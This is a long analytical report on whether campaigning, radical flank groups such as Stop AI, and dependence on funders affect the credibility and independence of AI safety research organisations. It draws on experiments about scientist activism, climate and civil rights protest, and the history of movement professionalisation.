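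Thürmer and colleagues point out that this experiment included no scientist who stayed out of activism, so it compared a scientist who joined the protest with one who had already endorsed it. That could explain why the two teams disagree about the individual scientist's credibility, but not why they disagree about the field's, because Dablander and colleagues did include a group that read about the protest with no scientist in it. It therefore remains unclear whether one researcher's protest harms the credibility of colleagues who did not take part.

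Dablander and colleagues also looked for benefits, but the scientist's involvement did not turn readers against drilling or make them more supportive of the activists. If a laboratory's staff gain nothing by appearing at a protest, even a small loss of credibility is a reason to stay away. But a single short text might be too weak to reveal either the benefits or the costs of protest.

### Taking a party's side

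Scientists lose much more credibility when they enter party politics. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 American presidential election. In the summer of 2021, Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and half read about the journal's new visual design.

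The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Even without the endorsement, they rated the journal's knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did, and the endorsement widened that gap to about 1.35.

The endorsement also changed Trump supporters' behaviour. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid. Of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement, about 23% asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. It had little effect on Biden supporters, and there was little sign that it changed anybody's opinion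 of the candidates.

Zhang notes that the experiment shows how such an endorsement can affect trust, which may not be how this one did, and that the effect on trust in scientists in general may be limited to very prominent journals. The experiment is still the most relevant of these to an organisation, because *Nature* spoke as an institution, while Dr Wilson spoke only for himself.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express partisan views. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg found a lot of political expression in the Twitter posts of 98,000 scientists between 2016 and 2022. They then asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academic profiles. Politically neutral scientists were rated the most credible, and ratings fell as posts became more strongly political. This held for both left-wing and right-wing posts, and ratings fell most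 among readers with opposing politics.

A protest can also become partisan even if its organisers don't want it to. The March for Science in April 2017 was meant to present science as non-partisan, but Kotcher's co-author warned beforehand that people might see it as a march against President Trump. Thürmer and colleagues report that the political scientist Matt Motta surveyed Americans just before and after the march and found that liberals' attitudes towards scientists had become more positive and conservatives' more negative. Other news at the time may have contributed, but the survey measured reactions to a real march, which had opponents and press coverage that an invented one lacks.

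### Making alarming predictions

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an alarming prediction. In *Controversy matters*, Wilson warned that flu was more dangerous than people had believed, even in the version where he proposed nothing. Every participant who read about flu read that warning, so the results can't show how it affected his credibility. *Narratives of hope and concern?*, a study of how climate scientists communicate, notes that researchers know less about the effects of voicing personal views and feelings than about the effects of advocacy.

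Unlike policy demands, predictions can also turn out to be wrong. If a researcher says that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2028 and it doesn't, people will remember, and the researcher will lose credibility. A survey that participants fill in minutes after reading the prediction can't measure that loss.

People who predict that superintelligence would kill everyone could not gain credibility from being right, because nobody would survive. But they usually predict nearer events as well, and readers can check those. Reassuring forecasts can also damage credibility if they prove wrong. Yudkowsky still criticises some of the moderates for once expecting human-level AI around 2050.

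### Audiences other than the public

Almost all the participants were ordinary members of the public, and most were American. The 135 journalists in Alabrese and colleagues' experiment are a useful exception, since journalists decide which researchers to quote. A laboratory also needs the trust of fellow scientists, legislators and AI companies, but these experiments provide little evidence about these groups.

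*Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats losing credibility with colleagues as a separate worry from losing it with the public, because colleagues are best placed to judge whether a scientist's work is objective. Thürmer and colleagues cite surveys in which scientists viewed environmental activism favourably on the whole, though about 10% in one survey thought that protesting might conflict with their role. But scientists who approve of activism in general may still read an activist's next paper more suspiciously, which these surveys did not test.

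Legislators might react more strongly than the public to partisan speech, because their jobs depend on a party, and less strongly to policy demands, because they hear them every day. This is a guess. Leicht reports that senior officials dismiss advice they can link to the big safety funders, which suggests that who pays a researcher may matter more to them than what the researcher says.

The experiments measured whether people found a scientist expert, honest and caring. An AI company could rate an assessor highly on all three and still not trust them with its secrets if they campaigned, so we can infer almost nothing from the ratings about whether embedded assessors could campaign and keep their access.

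### Slow damage and the cost of silence

A one-off experiment does not measure the effect of campaigning for years under one name while opponents try to discredit the organisation. Dr Wilson posted once and nobody answered him. In reality, rivals would quote his post whenever he published a finding, and journalists might mention it each time they introduced him. Colleagues who had never campaigned would share the reputation because they worked under the same name. Zhang did not follow participants up, so even the large effect of the *Nature* endorsement may have lasted for years or worn off within a week.

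German surveys give some idea of how opinion can change over a longer period. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 56% of Germans in September 2019 agreed that political decisions should be based on science, rising to 81% in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Over the same months, more people also came to agree that scientists should not get involved in politics. Evidently many people wanted scientists to inform political decisions without becoming politicians themselves. These changes cannot be attributed to scientists' prominence alone, because the pandemic changed so much else and the 2019 question was about climate change. Van Sebille and colleagues, however, suggest that steady advocacy might raise the credibility of climate scientists over time.

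Alabrese, in *Risks of Academics' Political Engagement on Social Media*, accepts that scientists protect public trust in them by remaining apolitical, but adds that public debates may then contain less scientific information. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people, of whom 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. Respondents rated scientists 4.0 out of 5 for competence but 3.3 for openness to other people's views, so scientists have some room to improve their standing by communicating more and listening more.

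These are answers to a general question, and people may feel differently about a particular scientist making a specific demand. The answers also vary by country and party. In an American survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Cologna and colleagues defined scientists broadly, as people who study subjects from physics to history, but did not mention AI.

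Researchers may risk more credibility by staying silent about their own opinions than by staying silent about policy. If a laboratory's staff expect a catastrophe and never say so, anyone who later learns what they expected may think they were hiding it.

Scientists who state their values openly can also lose credibility, according to two experiments reported in *Values in environmental research*. How much they lost seemed to depend partly on whether readers shared those values and whether the scientists' conclusions fitted them. The most useful comparison for an AI safety laboratory would be between a scientist who admits to a strong opinion and one whose strong opinion comes out later, but no experiment here tests this.

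### A laboratory that calls for a pause

None of the scientists in these experiments worked on AI, so applying the results to an AI safety laboratory takes some judgement. Calling for a pause means supporting a policy that most Americans favoured when polled in 2023. In that respect, a pause is more like limiting coal emissions than compulsory flu shots. If public opinion has not changed since, a laboratory that called for a pause would probably lose little credibility with the public, and might gain some.

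This could change even if the laboratory's wording stayed the same, because a laboratory has little control over who else takes up the policy it chooses. If one party adopted the pause and the other rejected it, as Holly Elmore fears, people would start to hear the same sentence as partisan, and Zhang's evidence would apply instead of Kotcher's.

Most of these laboratories are charities, so they could not endorse a candidate as *Nature* did, but their staff can still post about politics on their own accounts. Judging by Alabrese and colleagues' results, those posts are probably a greater risk to a laboratory's credibility than a paper that recommends a pause.

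Surprise seems to make the damage worse. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who were sure it had. Beall and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which an attempt to persuade lowered trust among readers who believed that climate scientists aim to inform and raised it among readers who believed that they aim to persuade. MIRI has openly asked for a halt, so another advertisement will surprise nobody. METR, which has a reputation for measurement, would have much more to lose from a single campaign.

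Audiences also consider whether scientists follow their own advice. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research in which climate scientists with a large carbon footprint lost a good deal of credibility. A laboratory that called for a pause while helping companies test new models would face similar doubts. It could reply that testing makes the models safer, but it would have to keep explaining this.

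Researchers may also lose credibility when advocacy takes them outside their expertise. *They never appear on TV*, a study of how Germans and South Africans see prominent scientists, found that people particularly dislike scientists who comment outside their own field. A researcher who measures what AI agents can do is within her field when she says that they are becoming dangerous, but she may be outside it when she says how China and the United States should verify a treaty.

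It is also hard to know whether the public would distinguish AI safety researchers from other AI scientists. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes a survey by Yang and colleagues in which people who trusted scientists and technology companies to develop AI responsibly were more supportive of its development. The people most likely to welcome a pause may therefore be those who trust AI scientists least. They might consider a researcher who criticises the companies more honest than other AI scientists, or they might distrust that researcher just as much.

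AI safety research differs from climate science most in how much readers have to take on trust. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide, so a climate scientist who campaigns against coal does not cast doubt on the figure of 400 parts per million. Readers of METR's work on Anthropic, however, have to take METR's word for evidence they can't see. A loss of 0.15 standard deviations in perceived competence would do a climate scientist little harm, but it might do real harm to an assessor like METR. A laboratory that publishes everything a critic needs to check its results can campaign with less risk to its credibility.

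## Whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones

Even a laboratory that never campaigns can gain or lose support because of what other groups do about AI. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. It is positive if a movement's more extreme groups increase support for its moderate ones, and negative if they reduce it. The sociologist Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, treats radicalism as relative, because it depends on how far outsiders see a group's aims, language and methods as legitimate. In his research on the American civil rights movement, he counted Martin Luther King's organisation among the radical groups.

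Extreme groups might make moderate ones look milder by contrast, since a petition seems mild to someone who has just read about a blockade. They might also improve the moderates' bargaining position, as Holly Elmore argues they do with meat companies. They can also attract attention that moderates then use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked this, and the group said it had not achieved its goals, but Rogers's organisation credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. More moderate groups then won policy changes.

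Radical groups would harm moderate ones mainly through guilt by association, when people who dislike the radicals decide that everyone else in the movement is like them. In warning that protesters could discredit serious AI safety organisations, Leicht assumes that this harm outweighs any benefit to moderate groups.

### The popularity of disruptive groups

Researchers largely agree that disruptive groups make themselves unpopular. For *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. In all six, participants supported a movement less when its members used extreme protests, meaning ones that people saw as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In five of the six, they also supported the movement's central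 cause less.

Sharing the protesters' politics made little difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives supported an anti-abortion group less after reading that its activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals reacted the same way to anti-Trump protesters who held up traffic. The dilemma in the title is that such protests reduce popular support but also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions. Activists seem not to recognise the loss of support. The researchers surveyed 121 of them, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme methods, which they believed would win popular support.

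It is less clear that disruption damages the cause. Joly found that the public dislikes obstructive climate protests, but that these protests have no significant effect on support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar results from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. But *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the largest of these experiments, found that 8,001 French participants became less supportive of climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, after reading about extreme protests, and that support fell further when the protests were more extreme.

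### Whether moderate groups gain

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) directly tested how radical groups affect moderate ones. They also separated radical methods from radical demands, although the two usually go together.

In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. The group's tactics varied independently of its goals: it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for climate groups. The first climate group wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within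 a year, and either marched or damaged companies' property.

Radical methods raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the second, about 0.14 standard deviations each time. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. The radical group lost nearly a full point of support in the first experiment. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, and support for the wider cause did not fall.

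Radical demands did not increase support for the moderate group in either experiment. This matters for AI safety because PauseAI and MIRI ask for far more than most policy organisations do but stay within the law. The experiments provide little evidence that a loud demand for a halt will make transparency rules look reasonable, as some people hope, although they measured support for groups and not for compromise policies.

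Simpson and his colleagues acknowledge that their design made a positive effect easier to find. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast, whereas in real life weeks might pass. The study also compared the effect of a radical second group with that of a peaceful second group, not with having no second group. Simpson and his colleagues add that if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one, the benefit could shrink or turn into harm.

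Later experiments have given mixed results. The French researchers looked for the same benefit to a moderate climate group and found none. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report two experiments in *The Radical Flank*. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, about a university's sustainable catering, but in the American one, about fracking, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

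### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In a study published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, Ostarek and colleagues measured the effect of a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas licences, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after.

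The share of people who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this as two million extra supporters, but the fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result. There was no comparison group, and a United Nations climate conference was in the news during the same fortnight.

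The researchers' better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. They did not become more supportive of climate policies, which might have happened if they had simply been following the conference. This is still only a small correlation, and the survey asked about both groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast. Social Change Lab suspects that the effect works best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates.

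Over a longer period, Just Stop Oil's opponents also made use of the group. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that British newspapers mentioned it far more often than Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace, but mostly in stories about unrest and crime. In their July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

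Coverage of oil and gas licences rose and fell with coverage of Just Stop Oil, so the protests probably helped put the issue on the agenda. But a Conservative minister called the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil", and the government cited the group when justifying new licences. Support for banning new licences fell that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall to the government's arguments rather than the protests, and they found no lasting turn against climate action.

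### Civil rights and political violence

Haines's original evidence was a study of donations to seven major civil rights organisations in the years up to 1970, described in Waging Nonviolence (2022). As radical black organisations became more prominent, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Haines concluded that the radicals had caused this, but the timing alone can't prove it. A group may turn to radical methods because its moderate rivals are already winning more support, in which case the rise in donations would come first.

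Militancy by radical groups might raise a moderate group's income without making it more popular with the public, because donors who want change but dislike militancy can give to the moderate group instead. AI safety organisations that depend on donations could benefit this way, though nobody has shown that they do.

Omar Wasow's 2020 study of black-led protests in the 1960s compared presidential results in 1964, 1968 and 1972 across counties at different distances from the protests, concentrating on counties that were more than 90% white (The World, *The power of protest*, 2020). The Democratic share of the vote was 1.6 to 2.5% higher near nonviolent protests.

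Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. To separate its effect from other influences on the 1968 election, Wasow used rainfall, which can keep people off the streets but is unlikely to change how they vote months later in any other way. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election. They also shifted news coverage and political debate from civil rights towards "social control". Moderate civil rights groups might have looked better by comparison but still faced a less sympathetic government.

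Armed groups are a more extreme case. In 2015, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined whether armed challenges affect the outcomes of simultaneous mass nonviolent campaigns. Simpson and colleagues cite their work among studies that found no evidence of an effect in either direction. Chenoweth and Schock also warned that findings about radical flanks tend to depend on which cases researchers choose. Those campaigns have little in common with AI politics, but the result is a reason not to assume that a threatening flank makes officials negotiate.

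### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the outcomes are separated, because a protest can help a moderate organisation while hurting the policy it wants.

| Evidence | Radical action | Support for moderate groups | Support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | blockades, vandalism | no measure | fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | property damage, calls for violence | rose by about 0.14 standard deviations | no change |
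| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | occupation, obstruction, damage | no gain | fell |
| Social Change Lab | motorway disruption | rose by 3.3 percentage points | rose, probably because of the climate conference |
| Wasow | violent protest | no measure | white voters moved towards the Republicans |

The remaining differences probably depend on whether people have heard of the moderate group and see it as separate from the radical one, because it can benefit from contrast only if they do. Simpson and colleagues guaranteed both by describing the moderate group to every participant, and Friends of the Earth was already a large, familiar charity. But voters in 1968 were choosing between parties, and voting for the Democrats was not the same as supporting the moderate wing of the civil rights movement.

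None of these studies tests Elmore's bargaining argument. A company might grant concessions to a moderate group to escape a blockade even if the blockade made the whole movement less popular. Surveys of the public can't show whether companies do this.

### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

AI safety gained a group with radical methods when Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter split from PauseAI and founded Stop AI. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

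Stop AI was also hostile to others in the field. According to Transformer, one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference that month and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. Another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, and the group criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky online, although he too wants AI development to stop. These disputes might at least have shown outsiders that Stop AI was separate from the people it criticised.

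In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michael Trazzi did the same for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi thought a one-day PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore, and told Transformer that the way to pressure a company is "by actually being annoying". The strikers appealed directly to the companies instead of asking governments to act.

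A hunger strike is radical in a different way from a blockade, because it mainly endangers the striker. *The activist's dilemma* defines extreme protest in terms of harm to others and disruption, so its results may not apply to hunger strikes. No survey seems to have measured how the public reacted to these strikes.

Two months later, during an internal dispute, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader of Stop AI and renounced nonviolence. Callers told police that he was threatening to kill people at OpenAI, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. These events made Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence much harder to explain to outsiders. The group said it had warned the authorities and AI companies itself, and later said it had removed both founders in 2025. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about the group in April 2026.

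PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. But Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man now accused of making the threats, so the group could still be linked to the radicals even though it had expelled them.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

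His known links to campaign groups were slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server about two years earlier, had no role and attended no events. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual in a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after being told it would.

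Critics treated the connection as much more important. Some commentators online called him a "PauseAI activist". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that "doomers", a term that covers researchers as well as protesters, should look at "what they have helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call for violence. She named Yudkowsky, whose institute does not run street protests.

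Weiss-Blatt's argument is about what people say, so a lawful organisation cannot answer it by pointing to its rules on protest. The argument would apply equally to a research paper that predicted extinction, and to some company leaders, including Altman, who have warned of disaster. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, denied that the field was to blame but accepted that arguments about such high stakes can be misread as justifying extreme acts. He wanted continuing work to prevent radicalisation.

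PauseAI replied that critics were using one man's actions to discredit peaceful advocacy. It also argued that without organised movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. A leader of Stop AI similarly said that nonviolent organising gives people an alternative to violence. This is plausible, and moderators on both groups' servers did discourage talk of violence. But the suspect found both groups and allegedly attacked anyway, so this discouragement was not enough in the only case available to examine.

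The suspect's state of mind also affects how far any group's language can explain the attack. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026), and he also faces federal charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said at a hearing on 8 July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Illness and frightening ideas could both have contributed, and a verdict might not establish how much each did.

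No pollster appears to have asked the public about AI safety groups both shortly before and after the attack. Polls at the time found most Americans pessimistic about AI, mainly because of concerns about jobs and human relationships, but polls from one point in time cannot show whether the attack changed public opinion.

### Whether audiences can tell the groups apart

The general public probably can't distinguish these organisations well. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and share some history, and PauseAI US is separate from the international PauseAI. Transformer published a guide to the groups for its readers, who follow AI closely, and then had to clarify that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI. Few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted after more than a year of national headlines, so not many will know that one AI group wants a pause and another wants a permanent ban.

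Research organisations are even less likely to benefit. Most people have never heard of METR or Redwood Research, so a blockade can't make these organisations look moderate by comparison. Someone who first hears about AI safety through an arrest or an attack may apply that impression to any AI safety researcher she comes across later.

Hostile politicians have a reason to treat moderate and radical groups as alike, even when they know the differences. British ministers did this with Labour and Just Stop Oil, and Krishnan's remark did much the same with AI safety. It is easier to do when the groups share funders.

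AI companies are much better informed. OpenAI announced its embedded assessments seven months after the attack on its chief executive, so it evidently did not hold the assessors responsible for Stop AI or the suspect. The condition for a positive effect therefore seems to hold best among company staff and other specialists. They might rather deal with researchers than protesters, as Elmore's bargaining argument predicts, but OpenAI had other reasons to want outside assessors, including the summer's security incidents.

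A research organisation therefore has little reason to count on help from a radical flank, and a serious act of violence could harm it far more than the modest gains in these studies would help it. It cannot control what radicals do, but Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may gain more if they openly distance themselves from radical methods. For a research organisation, that means objecting specifically to threats and violence. If it also denounced PauseAI's lawful marches, it would help its opponents treat all these groups as one.

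## What happens when a movement organisation professionalises

PauseAI began as one man's project, but by 2026 its leaders were telling donors that they had professionalised its operations and needed money to keep going. Professionalisation means replacing volunteers and informal leadership with paid staff, formal procedures and institutional funding. Sociologists have argued for over a century about whether this strengthens a movement or gradually turns it into something else. AI safety research organisations already depend on paid staff and have few volunteers to lose, so their greater worry is that funders may end up choosing their work.

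### Rival theories

Robert Michels, who had watched Europe's socialist parties grow, argued in 1911 that a few leaders end up controlling every large organisation. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. Later sociologists combined his argument with Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy. *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman, 1994) summarises the combined theory. According to this theory, leaders act cautiously to keep the organisation alive, avoid interference from powerful people and advance their own careers, and they discourage ordinary members from taking part.

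A director who thinks her laboratory is essential to human survival can conclude, without being cynical, that anything that threatens its funding puts everyone at risk.

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash replied in 1966 that movement organisations do not inevitably become more conservative or preoccupied with survival. The outcome depends on public sentiment, the organisation's leaders, its relations with other groups and whether it is succeeding. Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald (2012) look back on that paper in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* and note that an organisation may instead split, merge, become more radical or become more democratic. Kleidman cites research in which paid leaders were more radical than the volunteers. Because this theory allows almost any outcome, it is harder to refute than Michels's, and its usefulness depends on how well it explains which conditions lead to which outcome.

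McCarthy and Zald's *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973) described a newer kind of group, whose paid founders raise money instead of recruiting volunteers. Their 1977 paper, *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, made resources central to the whole theory. It started from the problem that most people will let others do the work of winning something everyone would enjoy, whereas earlier theorists had assumed that movements grow and shrink with people's grievances. A reading list for *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin course on social movements, calls some of the 1977 hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. AI safety fits the general idea well. Polls have found majorities for slowing AI down, yet protests have stayed small, and most of the steady work comes from groups whose donors pay for staff.

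Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1977 that poor people win concessions by defying the institutions they deal with every day, as strikers do. They believed that organisers who build a formal membership body divert people's energy from that defiance, and that the body comes to depend on elites and soon stops representing the people it was meant to serve.

Their argument concerns people who have almost no source of power other than disruption. METR's staff can measure what an AI agent can do, and they never had a crowd to demobilise. PauseAI has volunteers to lose, but it keeps to lawful protest, so it does not have much disruptive power either. Staying informal also has dangers. Jo Freeman's essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", from the early 1970s, argued that every group has leaders, and that those without formal recognition may not be accountable to anyone.

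### Professional leaders in the pro-choice movement

Suzanne Staggenborg tested some of these claims in 1988 by comparing American organisations that campaigned for abortion rights. She distinguished entrepreneurs, who start organisations, from professional managers, who make careers in organisations that already have a formal structure. She found that managers rarely start movements but are likely to care a great deal about the cause.

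NARAL, one of the movement's main national groups, began in 1969 as a campaign to repeal abortion laws and became more professional after the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in 1973. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* cites Staggenborg's finding that professionalising helped NARAL survive, lobby and bring lawsuits. Professional leadership also helped with coalition work, which is easier for people who can attend meetings during working hours.

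Local protest continued after the abortion rights movement professionalised. *Movement Professionalization* (Holland, 2004) quotes Staggenborg's reply to Piven and Cloward that formal organisations "do not necessarily defuse protest". While NARAL lobbied, local activists escorted women into clinics that opponents tried to block. However, *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) associates professionalisation with fewer new tactics and strategies, and contrasts the abortion rights movement with its opponents, many of whom were activists working alone.

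NARAL had a legal victory to defend, and lobbyists and lawyers are well suited to that work. Campaigners for a pause in AI development have not won anything comparable. They need new supporters and new tactics, and Staggenborg's findings give less reason to expect professional staff to supply those. An organisation like METR is closer to NARAL's position because it has to maintain its access and methods from year to year.

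Holland studied a smaller group that shows both the value of paid staff and the risk of relying on them. It formed in Knoxville, Tennessee, in 1982 to fight a $4 million cut in health care for the poor. The members were so afraid of misusing their first grant that they left it in the bank for months. They hired an organiser in 1984, and within two years had a budget of more than $50,000 and a larger staff. After he resigned, other organisers came and went, and for almost a year the group had no paid staff. Volunteers kept it going but could not take on new campaigns, and it recovered only after hiring a new director. Most of its money came from large foundations, yet its members were still people directly affected by the issues. Holland had sat on the group's board, so she was not a detached observer.

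Kleidman studied three American peace campaigns, the last of them the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, and found that staff could drive volunteers away, do their work for them or help them do it better. Each campaign had some mixture of these effects. He also noticed that the established peace groups, which ran on a small paid staff, set up separate organisations for their mass campaigns, partly because an organisation built to last through quiet years may be unable to absorb many new volunteers at once. This is a practical reason to divide the work, separate from any concern about reputation.

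Professional groups may also need volunteers more than they seem to. *Replacing Members with Managers* examined American peace, women's and human rights organisations and found that groups without members had not displaced membership groups. The number of membership groups affected how many professional groups people founded, apparently because members provide a base for professional advocacy.

### Foundation money and the civil rights movement

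In a 1986 paper, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied the money that foundations and other wealthy donors gave to the Black movement in the United States. They found that most of it went to moderate, fairly professional organisations and little to radical grassroots ones. The donors were responding to a movement that already existed, but Jenkins and Eckert argued that the money helped make the whole movement more moderate and demobilise its volunteers, an effect they called channelling.

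They still thought the professional groups had some use. Holland quotes their judgement that such groups "frequently played an effective role" by following up victories the grassroots movement had won. Herbert Haines, by contrast, stressed what moderate organisations gained from radical activity. Both accounts can be right, since a moderate group's income can rise while the movement around it shrinks.

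The Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s fit the pattern. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation preferred established organisations that worked in education and law.

Channelling doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If donors pay for litigation and not for marches, the litigators hire staff and the marchers go back to their jobs, even though every organisation keeps its original purpose. Movement capture happens inside an organisation. Anton Leicht worries mainly about capture by newcomers. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), applies the term to funders who use their money to influence a civil rights organisation's decisions. She thinks capture is most likely when an organisation is young and has few possible funders, or when its finances are unstable.

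### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Francis studies the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose leaders saw lynching and mob violence as the most urgent problem facing Black Americans. They organised demonstrations and got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, but the Senate did not pass it. In 1923 they won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair.

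The Garland Fund began in 1922 with about a million dollars that its founder, Charles Garland, had at first refused to inherit. He told the directors not to use grants to control anybody's policy. The fund's first grants to the NAACP, $2,500 and then $865.50, paid for publicity against lynching. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the fund's only Black director, advised the other directors to keep supporting that campaign. Fair funding for Black schools was the last of his five recommendations.

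In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to support only projects that they or their committees had sponsored. That autumn a committee proposed a legal campaign costing about $300,000. The smallest item in its budget was $10,000 for work on lynching. By 1930 the plan had shrunk to $100,000 for lawsuits about schools, railway carriages, juries and housing, with no campaign against lynching. The directors approved it by six votes to five.

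When the fund's treasurer accused the NAACP's Walter White of delay, White replied in a letter that if the treasurer would say specifically what he wanted, "I will give you what you want". When White sent the draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship". The Depression then destroyed much of the fund's wealth, and by 1933 the fund was offering only $10,000. The NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, thought this too little for two national campaigns and chose education. That work eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

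Francis also classified the topics in the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply. This fits her argument, but a board that has just accepted a large grant for education will naturally discuss education. The minutes show what the directors worked on, but White's letters are better evidence of what they would have preferred.

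The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagreed with Francis in a published exchange. Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, summarises Witt's view that the NAACP's leaders had subtly turned the fund's money to an agenda they already had. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, now finds the question of who co-opted whom less interesting. He describes "mutual remaking", in which Black organisations learned about organising from the unions the fund supported, and the unions learned how much their members' racism stood in their way. He attributes the close vote on the NAACP grant to Communist directors and their allies, who wanted the money for other Black groups. The board was therefore divided, and the NAACP's supporters had to fight for the grant.

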